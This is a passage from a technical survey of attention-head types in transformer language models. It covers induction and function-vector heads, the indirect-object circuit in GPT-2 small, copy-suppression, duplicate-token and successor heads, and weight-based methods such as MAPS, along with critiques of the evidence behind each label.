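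This correlation affects the results of ablation experiments. Earlier experiments, including those in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), found that removing induction heads damages few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt found the same, although removing FV heads did more damage. They then removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

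The results differed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from their using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities. An auditor who asked which heads are responsible for in-context learning would get a different list depending on which ability was meant.

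The comparison favours FV heads in one respect, because they are selected for how much they help with few-shot tasks, while induction heads are selected for prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt evaluated the ablations on tasks they had not used for scoring, which rules out heads that help only with the scoring tasks but does not remove this advantage. Their result is strong evidence that most heads with high prefix-matching scores are dispensable for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that induction as a computation is unimportant, because a head may apply the same mechanism to something more abstract than tokens and score low for prefix matching.

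### One kind turning into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also examined versions of seven models from the open Pythia family, saved during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. The heads that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout, so the study found no change in the opposite direction.

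Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone that the FV mechanism replaces once it works better. The second is that these heads are polysemantic, meaning that they still perform induction alongside other functions, so their attention on random tokens becomes less concentrated. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first because removing FV heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces performance, which would be surprising if FV heads worked by combining induction with something else. But the first conjecture does not explain FV heads that never had a high induction score.

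*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies HAPAX, a model whose training discourages verbatim copying, and finds that FV heads develop anyway. They therefore don't require strong pressure to copy. This doesn't refute the stepping-stone conjecture, because discouraging copying doesn't necessarily prevent induction heads from forming.

Whichever conjecture is right, a head can be an induction head at one point in training and an FV head later. Its label therefore applies to a particular version of the model, and a catalogue entry might need rechecking after further training.

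FV heads may not be a single type either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth, with two possible answers. Among candidate FV heads, "writers" supported the right answer and "cancellers" suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing the writers and removing the cancellers shifted the model's preference between the answers in opposite directions. Removing both groups left the preference unchanged on average, so ablating them only together would have suggested that these heads have no effect.

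That model got only 54.6% right before any ablation, barely above chance, so its heads may not be typical of a model that can do the task. One group of cancellers also supported the right answer when Wang tested it on antonyms, so "canceller" describes what a head does on a given task and would be misleading as a permanent label.

### New types or new tests?

Several later papers define their own variants of the induction head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) lists concept, semantic, n-gram and symbolic induction heads. N-gram heads, the simplest of these, match several preceding tokens instead of one, as the head in Scherlis's test partly did. They should also pass the ordinary prefix-matching test on repeated random text.

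Semantic induction heads have much less in common with the original induction heads. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) looks for heads that attend to one word in a relation, such as a subject, and raise the logit of the other, such as its predicate. This criterion requires neither an earlier occurrence of the current token nor copying, so it identifies a different function despite the similar name. It is closer to the criteria for syntactic heads in the BERT studies, but it also tests the head's output.

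Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) described **symbolic induction heads** in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B triples of random tokens that follow a rule, either ABA (*cat pen cat*) or ABB (*cat pen pen*), and let it complete the last triple. To find heads that carry the abstract role and not the word, they built pairs of prompts with the same right answer. For example, *fig* completes both *fig toe* under ABA, where it repeats the first item, and *toe fig* under ABB, where it repeats the second. Patching a head's output from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as *fig* if the head carries the word, but change it to *toe* if the head carries the role "second item".

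Across heads, this score had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix matching but 0.82 with the FV score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same heads. The evidence comes from a single model, and the agreement may be somewhat inflated because both scores come from patching on the same two rules, while prefix matching comes from attention on unrelated text. But on this evidence, "symbolic induction head" is mainly a new name for an FV head, with a proposed mechanism. A catalogue that listed the two types separately would probably count many heads twice.

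Concept induction heads are the strongest candidates for a separate type. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested for them using words that consist of several tokens, such as *w-ax-wing*. Before the model has produced *w*, a head that copies token by token should make only the next token, *w*, more likely, while a head that copies the whole word should also make *ax* more likely. The researchers measured both effects by patching in four models, and found little overlap between the top-scoring heads for each effect and no correlation between the scores.

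A second test, based on attention patterns, gave similar results. In Llama-2-7B, heads that copy single tokens tended to attend to the next token, whereas heads that copy concepts tended to attend to the last token of the next word. The correlations between the patching scores and the matching attention scores were 0.63 and 0.44, so the two tests show the same general pattern but will give different results for many individual heads.

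Ablation also distinguished the two kinds. Llama-2-7B got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms when its top concept heads were removed, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the top token heads instead made it fail at copying nonsense, though it could still translate. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence verbatim, it paraphrased the sentence. Two other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

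Concept heads and FV heads also do different things, although in each of the two Llama models one head scored highest on both measures. Patching the top concept heads from one translation prompt into another changed which word the model produced but not the language, while patching the top FV heads changed the language but not the word.

Other heads also fit more than one description. In Llama-2-7B, head L11H2 ranks third for copying single tokens but also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a whole word.

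## The head classes of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Unlike induction heads, which are defined for any text, some head types are defined by their role in one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues sorted 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into seven classes by what they contribute when the model processes a single kind of sentence. Many later studies use these classes as a reference, and researchers now grade AI agents against them, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) discusses.

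In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. It could find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and produce the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of *Mary* minus that of *John*. It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which makes *Mary* about 35 times as likely as *John*.

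### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it, so it can't show which later component depends on the head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes the input to one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the normal sentence again with all heads frozen at their saved outputs, except the head under study, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Record what the receiver (for example, a later head's query) would now compute.
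3. Run the normal sentence once more with the recorded value in the receiver, and let everything after it respond as usual. The drop in the logit difference shows how much this path matters.

*Interpretability in the Wild* first identified the heads that directly affect the model's final output, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the early layers. At each stage, it inspected attention patterns and ran further tests to work out what the heads were doing.

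### The seven classes

The table follows the information forwards through the model, using the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | from *went* to the first *John* | mark *went* as the word after *John* |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | from the second *John* to the first | signal that *John* is a repeat |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | from the second *John* to *went* | send the same signal by another route |
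| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | from the last word to the second *John* | steer the name movers away from *John* |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | from the last word to *Mary* | raise the logit of *Mary* |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | from the last word to *Mary* | lower the logit of *Mary* |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | from the last word to various names | mostly stand in for missing name movers |

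The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 match prefixes and copy as expected on repeated random tokens, but they have an unusual role in this task. Raising the logit of *went* would not help here, and later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first *John*. Knowing that a head is an induction head would not have revealed this role. Wang and colleagues also looked for GPT-2's other route to induction, which runs through the induction heads' queries, and found no significant effect on this task.

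The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put about half of their attention on the second *John* and change the name movers' queries. They send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results fit a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}},$$

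where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 when the signal concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred *John* almost as strongly as it had preferred *Mary*.

Evidence for the name movers comes from the weights as well as from patching. Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV matrix and checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was for more than 95% of names in all three name movers, compared with less than 20% in an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign of the matrix reversed.

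This account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads, at the positions where they act in the circuit, and mean-ablated the rest while leaving the MLPs in place, 87% of the logit difference remained. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst set, the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the original logit difference, so the model must have other ways of doing the task.

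Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of *Mary*, the correct answer, should make errors more likely. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model gave *John* a higher probability than *Mary* from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of *John* instead lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

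### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads in the last three layers compensated. They repeated path patching with the name movers removed and selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

These eight backup name movers don't share a mechanism. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first *John*, and one attended to the second. All eight contribute more when the name movers are missing. Seeing this requires the ablation, so nobody could assign a head to this class by observing the intact model.

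Backup heads make ablation an unreliable criterion for the other classes too. Path patching shows that the name movers have the largest direct effects on the answer, yet ablating them causes only the 5% drop. The usual check, whether a circuit reproduces the model's logit difference, does not reveal the problem either. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads passed it about as well as the full circuit, and only removing further heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

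Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

### Negative name movers become copy-suppression heads

Some heads in the circuit oddly work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, L10H7, on ordinary web text and found a more general function that isn't specific to names or indirect objects. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, the early layers of GPT-2 small might complete "All's fair in love and" with *love*. L10H7 suppresses *love*, which makes *war* more likely. In the IOI task, the head suppresses *Mary* because the name movers predict it and it has already appeared.

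Their evidence comes partly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits fall most. For 95.7%, a query that predicts the token matches that same token better than any other. They then deleted everything from the head except these behaviours. At each position they kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and they kept only the part of its output that lowers the attended token. The share of the head's effect that survives is

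$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%,$$

where each $D$ measures how far the model's predictions move from normal (the average KL divergence), first with only copy suppression kept and then with the head's direct effect removed entirely. This is unusually strong support for a head label, because it covers ordinary text and says how much of the head's work the label explains. It doesn't explain when the head suppresses a word strongly and when only weakly.

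The new definition also applies to other models better than the old one does. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most on the attention part of the weight test were among the three with the most negative effect on IOI. McDougall and colleagues found weaker examples in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. Without the name movers, nothing predicts *Mary* strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Backup heads instead raise the logits of names they attend to, and they attend less to a name when the name movers are predicting it. It is unclear what they respond to, because most barely changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents the predicted name from the name movers' output.

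L10H7 has a third label, "anti-induction" head, because when a sequence of random tokens repeats, it lowers the logit of the token that came next the first time. It ranked first in GPT-2 small for both anti-induction and copy suppression. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that it also scores highly as an induction head, since their score measures only where a head attends. An automated catalogue based only on attention would therefore group L10H7 with induction heads, which raise the repeated token's logit.

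### Which heads are duplicate-token heads?

The definition of duplicate-token heads has been more stable than the list of heads in the class. Wang and colleagues included L0H10 but called it "fuzzy" because its attention also spread to the words between the duplicate tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues later replaced it with L0H5.

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified L0H5 with a different test. The paper compares some heads to Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items have occurred. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has stored, but it sometimes gives false alarms, more often as it fills up. Balogh used 100 sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", along with versions that had no repeated word or replaced the repeat with a synonym. Four heads attended to the repeated word at 51 to 146 times the baseline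 rate, compared with 2.7 times for the next head, which is an unusually clear gap for a head type.

A further experiment kept the text at 200 tokens and varied the number of different tokens in it. A head gave a false alarm when a new token put more than a tenth of its attention on the earlier text. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 4% for L0H1 or 0.7% for L0H5. L1H11's rate rose from 63% with five different tokens to 100% with fifty. L3H0 gave a false alarm every time, as did several control heads, so Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a general "prefix-attention" head.

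That leaves three different lists of three heads for what looks like one function. Wang and colleagues list L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0; Yamagiwa and colleagues list L0H1, L0H5 and L3H0; and Balogh lists L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11. Only L0H1 appears in all three, and the Jaccard overlap between Wang and colleagues' list and Balogh's is 0.2.

Some of this disagreement is about the definition. L3H0 still gave a repeated word 28% of its attention, compared with a baseline of 0.5%. The false alarms show that it also attends to earlier text when nothing repeats. That should disqualify it as a Bloom filter, but the IOI definition doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues had already checked L0H1 and L3H0 on random tokens, although Balogh argues that the Bloom filter category is new partly because its heads respond to any repeated token and not only to names.

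The evidence that these heads work like Bloom filters is limited. The theoretical curve fits only L1H11, and that fit rests on five data points, three of them at 100%. L0H1 and L0H5 give far fewer false alarms than a classical Bloom filter of their size could. The evidence is also purely behavioural, and ablating the heads affected new tokens as well as repeated ones, so they have other functions too. The finding that some early heads detect repeats does hold up. Balogh found such heads in all four trained models tested (three sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M) and none in an untrained one.

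### Comparing heads through their weights

Path patching needs a task and a set of prompts. Yamagiwa and colleagues asked how much of the circuit one can recover from the weights alone. In GPT-2 small, a head's output weights can write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its query weights read from another. If a later head reads the directions that an earlier head writes to, the two may work together. The Projection Kernel measures this overlap:

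$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{\top} U' \rVert_F^2.$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces $S$ and $S'$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span $S$, the columns of $U'$ do the same for $S'$, and the last expression is the sum of the squared entries of $U^{\top}U'$. If two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 10. Two random subspaces of this size score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. Unlike the older Composition Score, the measure does not depend on how large the weights are.

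Some of the highest scores match connections in the IOI circuit. The output of S-inhibition head L8H10 overlaps strongly with the queries of name mover L9H6 and of two backup name movers. Other known connections, including those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, don't appear even among the top 30.

Heads of the same class also tend to have overlapping subspaces. A pair from the same class had more overlap than a pair that doesn't share a class about 81% of the time. But same-class pairs are so rare that most of the top-ranked pairs don't share a class (the area under the precision–recall curve is 0.047). The measure can support a label or suggest where to look, but it can't assign heads to classes.

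Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using IOI labels from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. When they ranked links between heads, the Projection Kernel placed labelled heads nearer the top than the Composition Score did (average areas of 0.27 against 0.14 in BLOOM and 0.25 against 0.19 in Qwen). This suggests that the Projection Kernel is useful beyond GPT-2. It is weaker evidence on whether the classes are the same in the three models, because the labels were an input to the test.

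### Can a 124-million-parameter model do the task?

Reported results for GPT-2 small range from 13% to over 99%. Two differences explain most of this.

The model's measured success rate depends partly on the metric. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked *Mary* above *John* in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The average probability of *Mary* was only 49%, so much of the remainder presumably went to words that were neither name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, required the first word the same model generated to be the right name, and it succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Many of the failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of these and on 7.5% of the others.

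The other difference is the model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that "GPT-2 124M" produces the right name 13% of the time and ranks it above the subject 57% of the time, and concludes that GPT-2 small can't do the task. The 57% uses the same metric as the 99.3%, so the choice of metric can't explain the gap. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), lists "GPT-2 124M" as a nanoGPT model trained on the FineWeb web dataset, so it has the same architecture as OpenAI's model but different weights. Xu's low scores almost certainly come from this model, so they don't contradict the original circuit. They show that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a model will learn the task.

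### The classes in other tasks and models

The task doesn't require seven classes of head. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads that solved a symbolic version perfectly. If the same classes appear in larger language models, it is probably because those models also use them for other tasks.

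There is some evidence that other tasks use the same components as IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. Most of the components in the IOI circuit were also in the circuit for the colour task. Despite this overlap, GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name on IOI but got only 49.6% on the colour task.

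*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through training in models of several sizes. At each checkpoint, it measured the share of the effect at each stage of the circuit that came from heads of known classes, and these shares mostly stayed level. This supports the claim that the types persist, but the individual heads could still have changed. The cut-off for name movers was also loose, since a copy score above 10% was enough, whereas the original three scored above 95% on Wang and colleagues' version of the test.

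Xu's results were much less uniform in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks. All three ranked the right name above the subject on more than 99% of prompts.

Xu selected heads by attention pattern. "Name movers" were the five heads that attended most to the right name relative to the subject, and "S-inhibition" heads were five that favoured the subject. Previous-token and induction heads had to pass a threshold. Xu then mean-ablated each group. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model's top token was the right name, with averages over ten random sets of heads from the same layers in brackets.

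| Model (accuracy before) | Previous-token | Induction | Name mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (90.4%) | −82 | −1 | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B (87.8%) | +6 | −3 | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE (58.6%) | +26 | −1 | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

A different class mattered most in each model. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads almost eliminated the ability but left accuracy unchanged on a task about comparing years, so the ablation hadn't simply broken the model. In OLMoE, removing these heads improved performance.

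Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern doesn't reveal its causal role. Pythia's L13H1 is the clearest example. It attends to the correct name about 20 times as much as to the subject, yet removing it along with the next four name movers slightly improved accuracy. Xu calls such heads "correlates" of the task.

But we would expect roughly the same result if Pythia had backup heads. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, yet they are still considered to have a causal role. In Xu's experiments, removing Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together reduced accuracy to 37.6%, about 20 points lower than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model then slightly preferred the subject. So Pythia's name movers do seem to matter once other heads are gone. Xu's criterion is also weaker than the original one, which required a direct effect on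 the output and evidence of copying. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether attention alone can identify causally important heads, but a weaker test of whether Pythia has name movers in the original sense.

Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads did not change accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so they do contribute to the task. For OLMo, the control was at first a single random draw of heads. Removing those heads improved accuracy by 5 points, which made the real S-inhibition heads look infinitely more important than the control. With ten draws, they looked about 5 times as important.

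Xu ran three more tasks, and one gives more convincing evidence that a head's attention does not establish its causal role. The model is told where two people live and must name the city of one of them. Removing the five Pythia heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sinks and chose again, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where the heads that mattered were mostly sinks, so no simple filter on attention patterns worked for both models.

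Xu reports that, across the four tasks and three models, no two combinations of task and model had the same most important class with the same size of effect. This is weak evidence of instability, because effects on different tasks would rarely be equal anyway. But OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks, which Xu suggests may be typical of mixture-of-experts models. Each model had only one training run, so the differences between models could come from architecture, data or the random seed.

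A study of translation took a more direct approach to the gap between attention and function. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, looked at words whose translation depends on context. For instance, the German for *it* depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. They distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that a head has the function of linking such a word to its cue:

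- The head normally attends from the word to the cue.
- The model does worse when one forces this attention down to 1%.
- The model does better when one forces it up to 99%.

Maka and colleagues concentrated on the last of these, in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some heads improved translation when they attended more to the cue, and some did so for several relations. But a head's average attention to a relation did not reliably predict its effect on performance. Maka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that several heads can do the same work. Part of the mismatch may instead arise because a head that already attends strongly to the cue has little room to improve.

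## Successor heads and types read from a head's weights

Some researchers classify heads by their weights alone, without a task or prompts. Wang and colleagues used a weight test to confirm that name movers copy names. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) went further and used such a test to define a type, the successor head. These heads turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as *Monday* into *Tuesday* or *two* into *three*.

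### The succession test

Gould and colleagues take a token's embedding $e_t$ (the vector that represents the token at the start of the model), pass it through the first MLP, and multiply the result by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix:

$$\ell_t = \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)\, W_{OV}\, W_U.$$

This is Elhage and colleagues' path from an input token to the output logits, with the first MLP added.

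The test set has eight classes of tokens: the numerals 1 to 200, number words up to *twenty*, *first* to *tenth*, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head passes on a token if it gives the token's successor a higher logit than any other member of the class. Suppose a head, given *Monday*, assigns logits of 5 to *Tuesday*, 4 to *Wednesday* and 9 to *the*. It passes, because *the* isn't a day. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes, and a successor head must score above one half.

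Numerals make up about two thirds of the listed tokens, so a head could qualify as a successor head without being able to increment days or months. Scoring each class separately would avoid this, and Gould and colleagues plot such scores for the best heads in three models.

Researchers have found successor heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But no head in GPT-2 Large scores high enough to meet the threshold for the label. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next head, a clear gap that few head types have, so its label hardly depends on where the threshold is set.

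There is also some evidence of a shared mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into recurring directions, and found ten directions in the first MLP's output that roughly correspond to a number's last digit. *2*, *32* and *February* share one of them. A classifier trained only on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, including month names and number words. When the researchers replaced the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for *fifth*, the head favoured *eighth*. Such edits didn't work for days or letters. Similar directions appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a GPT-2 Medium trained at Stanford.

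### What else the best-studied successor head does

A weight test covers only the tokens that researchers choose to test. To find out what L12H0 does on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They mean-ablated the head's direct contribution to the output and recorded where the model's predictions got worse. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's total benefit. With resample ablation, the share was 33%, and three further behaviours contributed about a tenth each:

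- completing acronyms, such as *MT* after "Microsoft Test Manager (";
- copying an earlier token;
- predicting a later item in a series that isn't the immediate successor, such as *third* after *first*.

About a third of the benefit fitted none of these categories. "Successor head" is therefore an accurate label for L12H0 but describes less than half of its measured usefulness. The label is a better guide to which head matters for succession. In each of 64 prompts with numbered lists, L12H0 contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

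Xu tested succession in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, with less consistent results. The models had to continue 118 five-item sequences, and Xu ablated the five heads in each model that attended most strongly from the last item to itself. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia, 81 in OLMo and 2 in OLMoE. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by an average of 21, 58 and 21 points, with standard deviations of 18 to 32. In OLMoE, ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points.

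These results are weak evidence about successor heads as Gould and colleagues define them, because that definition doesn't involve attention. In Pythia, the top head in Xu's selection placed 91% of its attention on the previous token. In OLMo, all five selected heads were in layer 0. Heads in that layer can't read the first MLP's output, so they can't use the mechanism that the succession test measures. A direct replication would compute the successor score in these models and ablate the heads that pass.

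### MAPS: from one relation to twenty

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, generalised this kind of test into a method called MAPS. It has four steps:

1. Compute $M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$, where $E$ holds the embeddings of all tokens and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. $M$ has a row for each input token and a column for each output token. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion scores per head. In most models, they first pass the embeddings through the first MLP, as Gould and colleagues do.
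2. Choose a relation $R$, such as "country to capital", and collect a list $D_R$ of word pairs that express it, such as (*France*, *Paris*).
3. For each pair $(s,t)$, check whether $t$ is among the $k$ highest scores in the row for $s$. The relation score is the share of pairs for which it is:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\,\right].$$

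4. Label the head as implementing the relation if the score is at least 15%.

Reversing the sign of $M$ gives a test for heads that suppress the second word. Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for most relations, but used 25 in Llama-3.1 because its larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word. For copying, they used stricter limits of 1 and 3.

MAPS was applied to 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. The relations cover factual knowledge, grammar, translation, and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread. In the other five models, no random matrix implemented any of the relations.

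MAPS and the succession test are strict in different ways, which affects how many heads get a label. In MAPS the right word has to outrank nearly the whole vocabulary, but for only 15% of pairs. One of the 20 relations maps a year to the following year, and between 14 and 47 heads qualified in each of the four models where Elhelo and Geva tested it. Some of these heads may not increment at all. The following year only has to be among a head's top ten outputs, so a head that returns a range of nearby years could pass. L15H3 in Pythia 6.9B links historical figures to years, and its top outputs for *1861* are 1861, 1863, 1860, 1864 and 1870.

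The same relations recur across models, and the best head for a given relation often scores about as high in one model as in another. But many heads implement a relation to some degree, and their scores vary widely, so the number of heads counted for each relation depends heavily on the cut-off. Heads also often have several labels. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the labelled heads implemented relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

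### Do the labels predict behaviour?

Elhelo and Geva first compared each relation score with what the head outputs when the model reads a short prompt such as "This is a document about England". When they forced the head to attend only to the last word, the two measures correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations in Llama-3.1 8B. With normal attention, many correlations stayed high but some fell. For example, the correlation for finding a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and in Pythia 6.9B the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

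They then removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on questions that require that relation. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model and relation | Heads with the label | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 97 | 0 | 95 |
| Pythia 12B, year to next year | 22 | 56 | 92 | 0 | 87 |
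| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 89 | 22 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 94 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 26 | 118 | 84 | 29 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 28 | 133 | 96 | 90 | 96 |

The capital-city results are impressive. In Pythia 12B, the same ablation left accuracy on control tasks unchanged at about 90%, so it hadn't simply broken the model. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models, and removing 54 heads for English-to-Spanish translation did no harm. Those models may have other ways of doing these tasks.

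The experiment shows that the ranking contains causal information, but it is weaker evidence for the labels because it doesn't test whether the heads above the 15% threshold are the ones that matter. Elhelo and Geva removed heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150 or 250, so most of the removed heads in the table did not meet that threshold. They also drew the random heads from the whole model, although labelled heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so the control isn't matched by layer.

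### Describing a head without a list of relations

MAPS can also start from a head and look for its function. The largest entries in $M$ would be a poor guide, because tokens with long embedding vectors dominate them. Elhelo and Geva instead look for the tokens that the head amplifies most relative to their original length:

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

They take the top 30 tokens, list the five highest-scoring outputs for each, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. Some of the patterns are easy to recognise. In Pythia 6.9B, L16H11 maps *week* to *month* and *month* to *year*, and L22H13 maps medical terms to parts of the body, such as *retinal* to *eye*.

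GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The true share is probably lower. Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads and found that GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. In 87% of the errors, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. GPT-4o therefore described false patterns for about 17% of all heads, which would leave roughly 45% with a real one. It rarely missed a pattern, so most of the remaining heads probably have none that this method can find.

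### Sorting heads by their singular values

The succession test and MAPS both use the OV matrix. One can also study the QK matrix by splitting it into pairs of directions, one for the reading token and one for the token it might attend to. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how much the attention score rises when both tokens match their directions.

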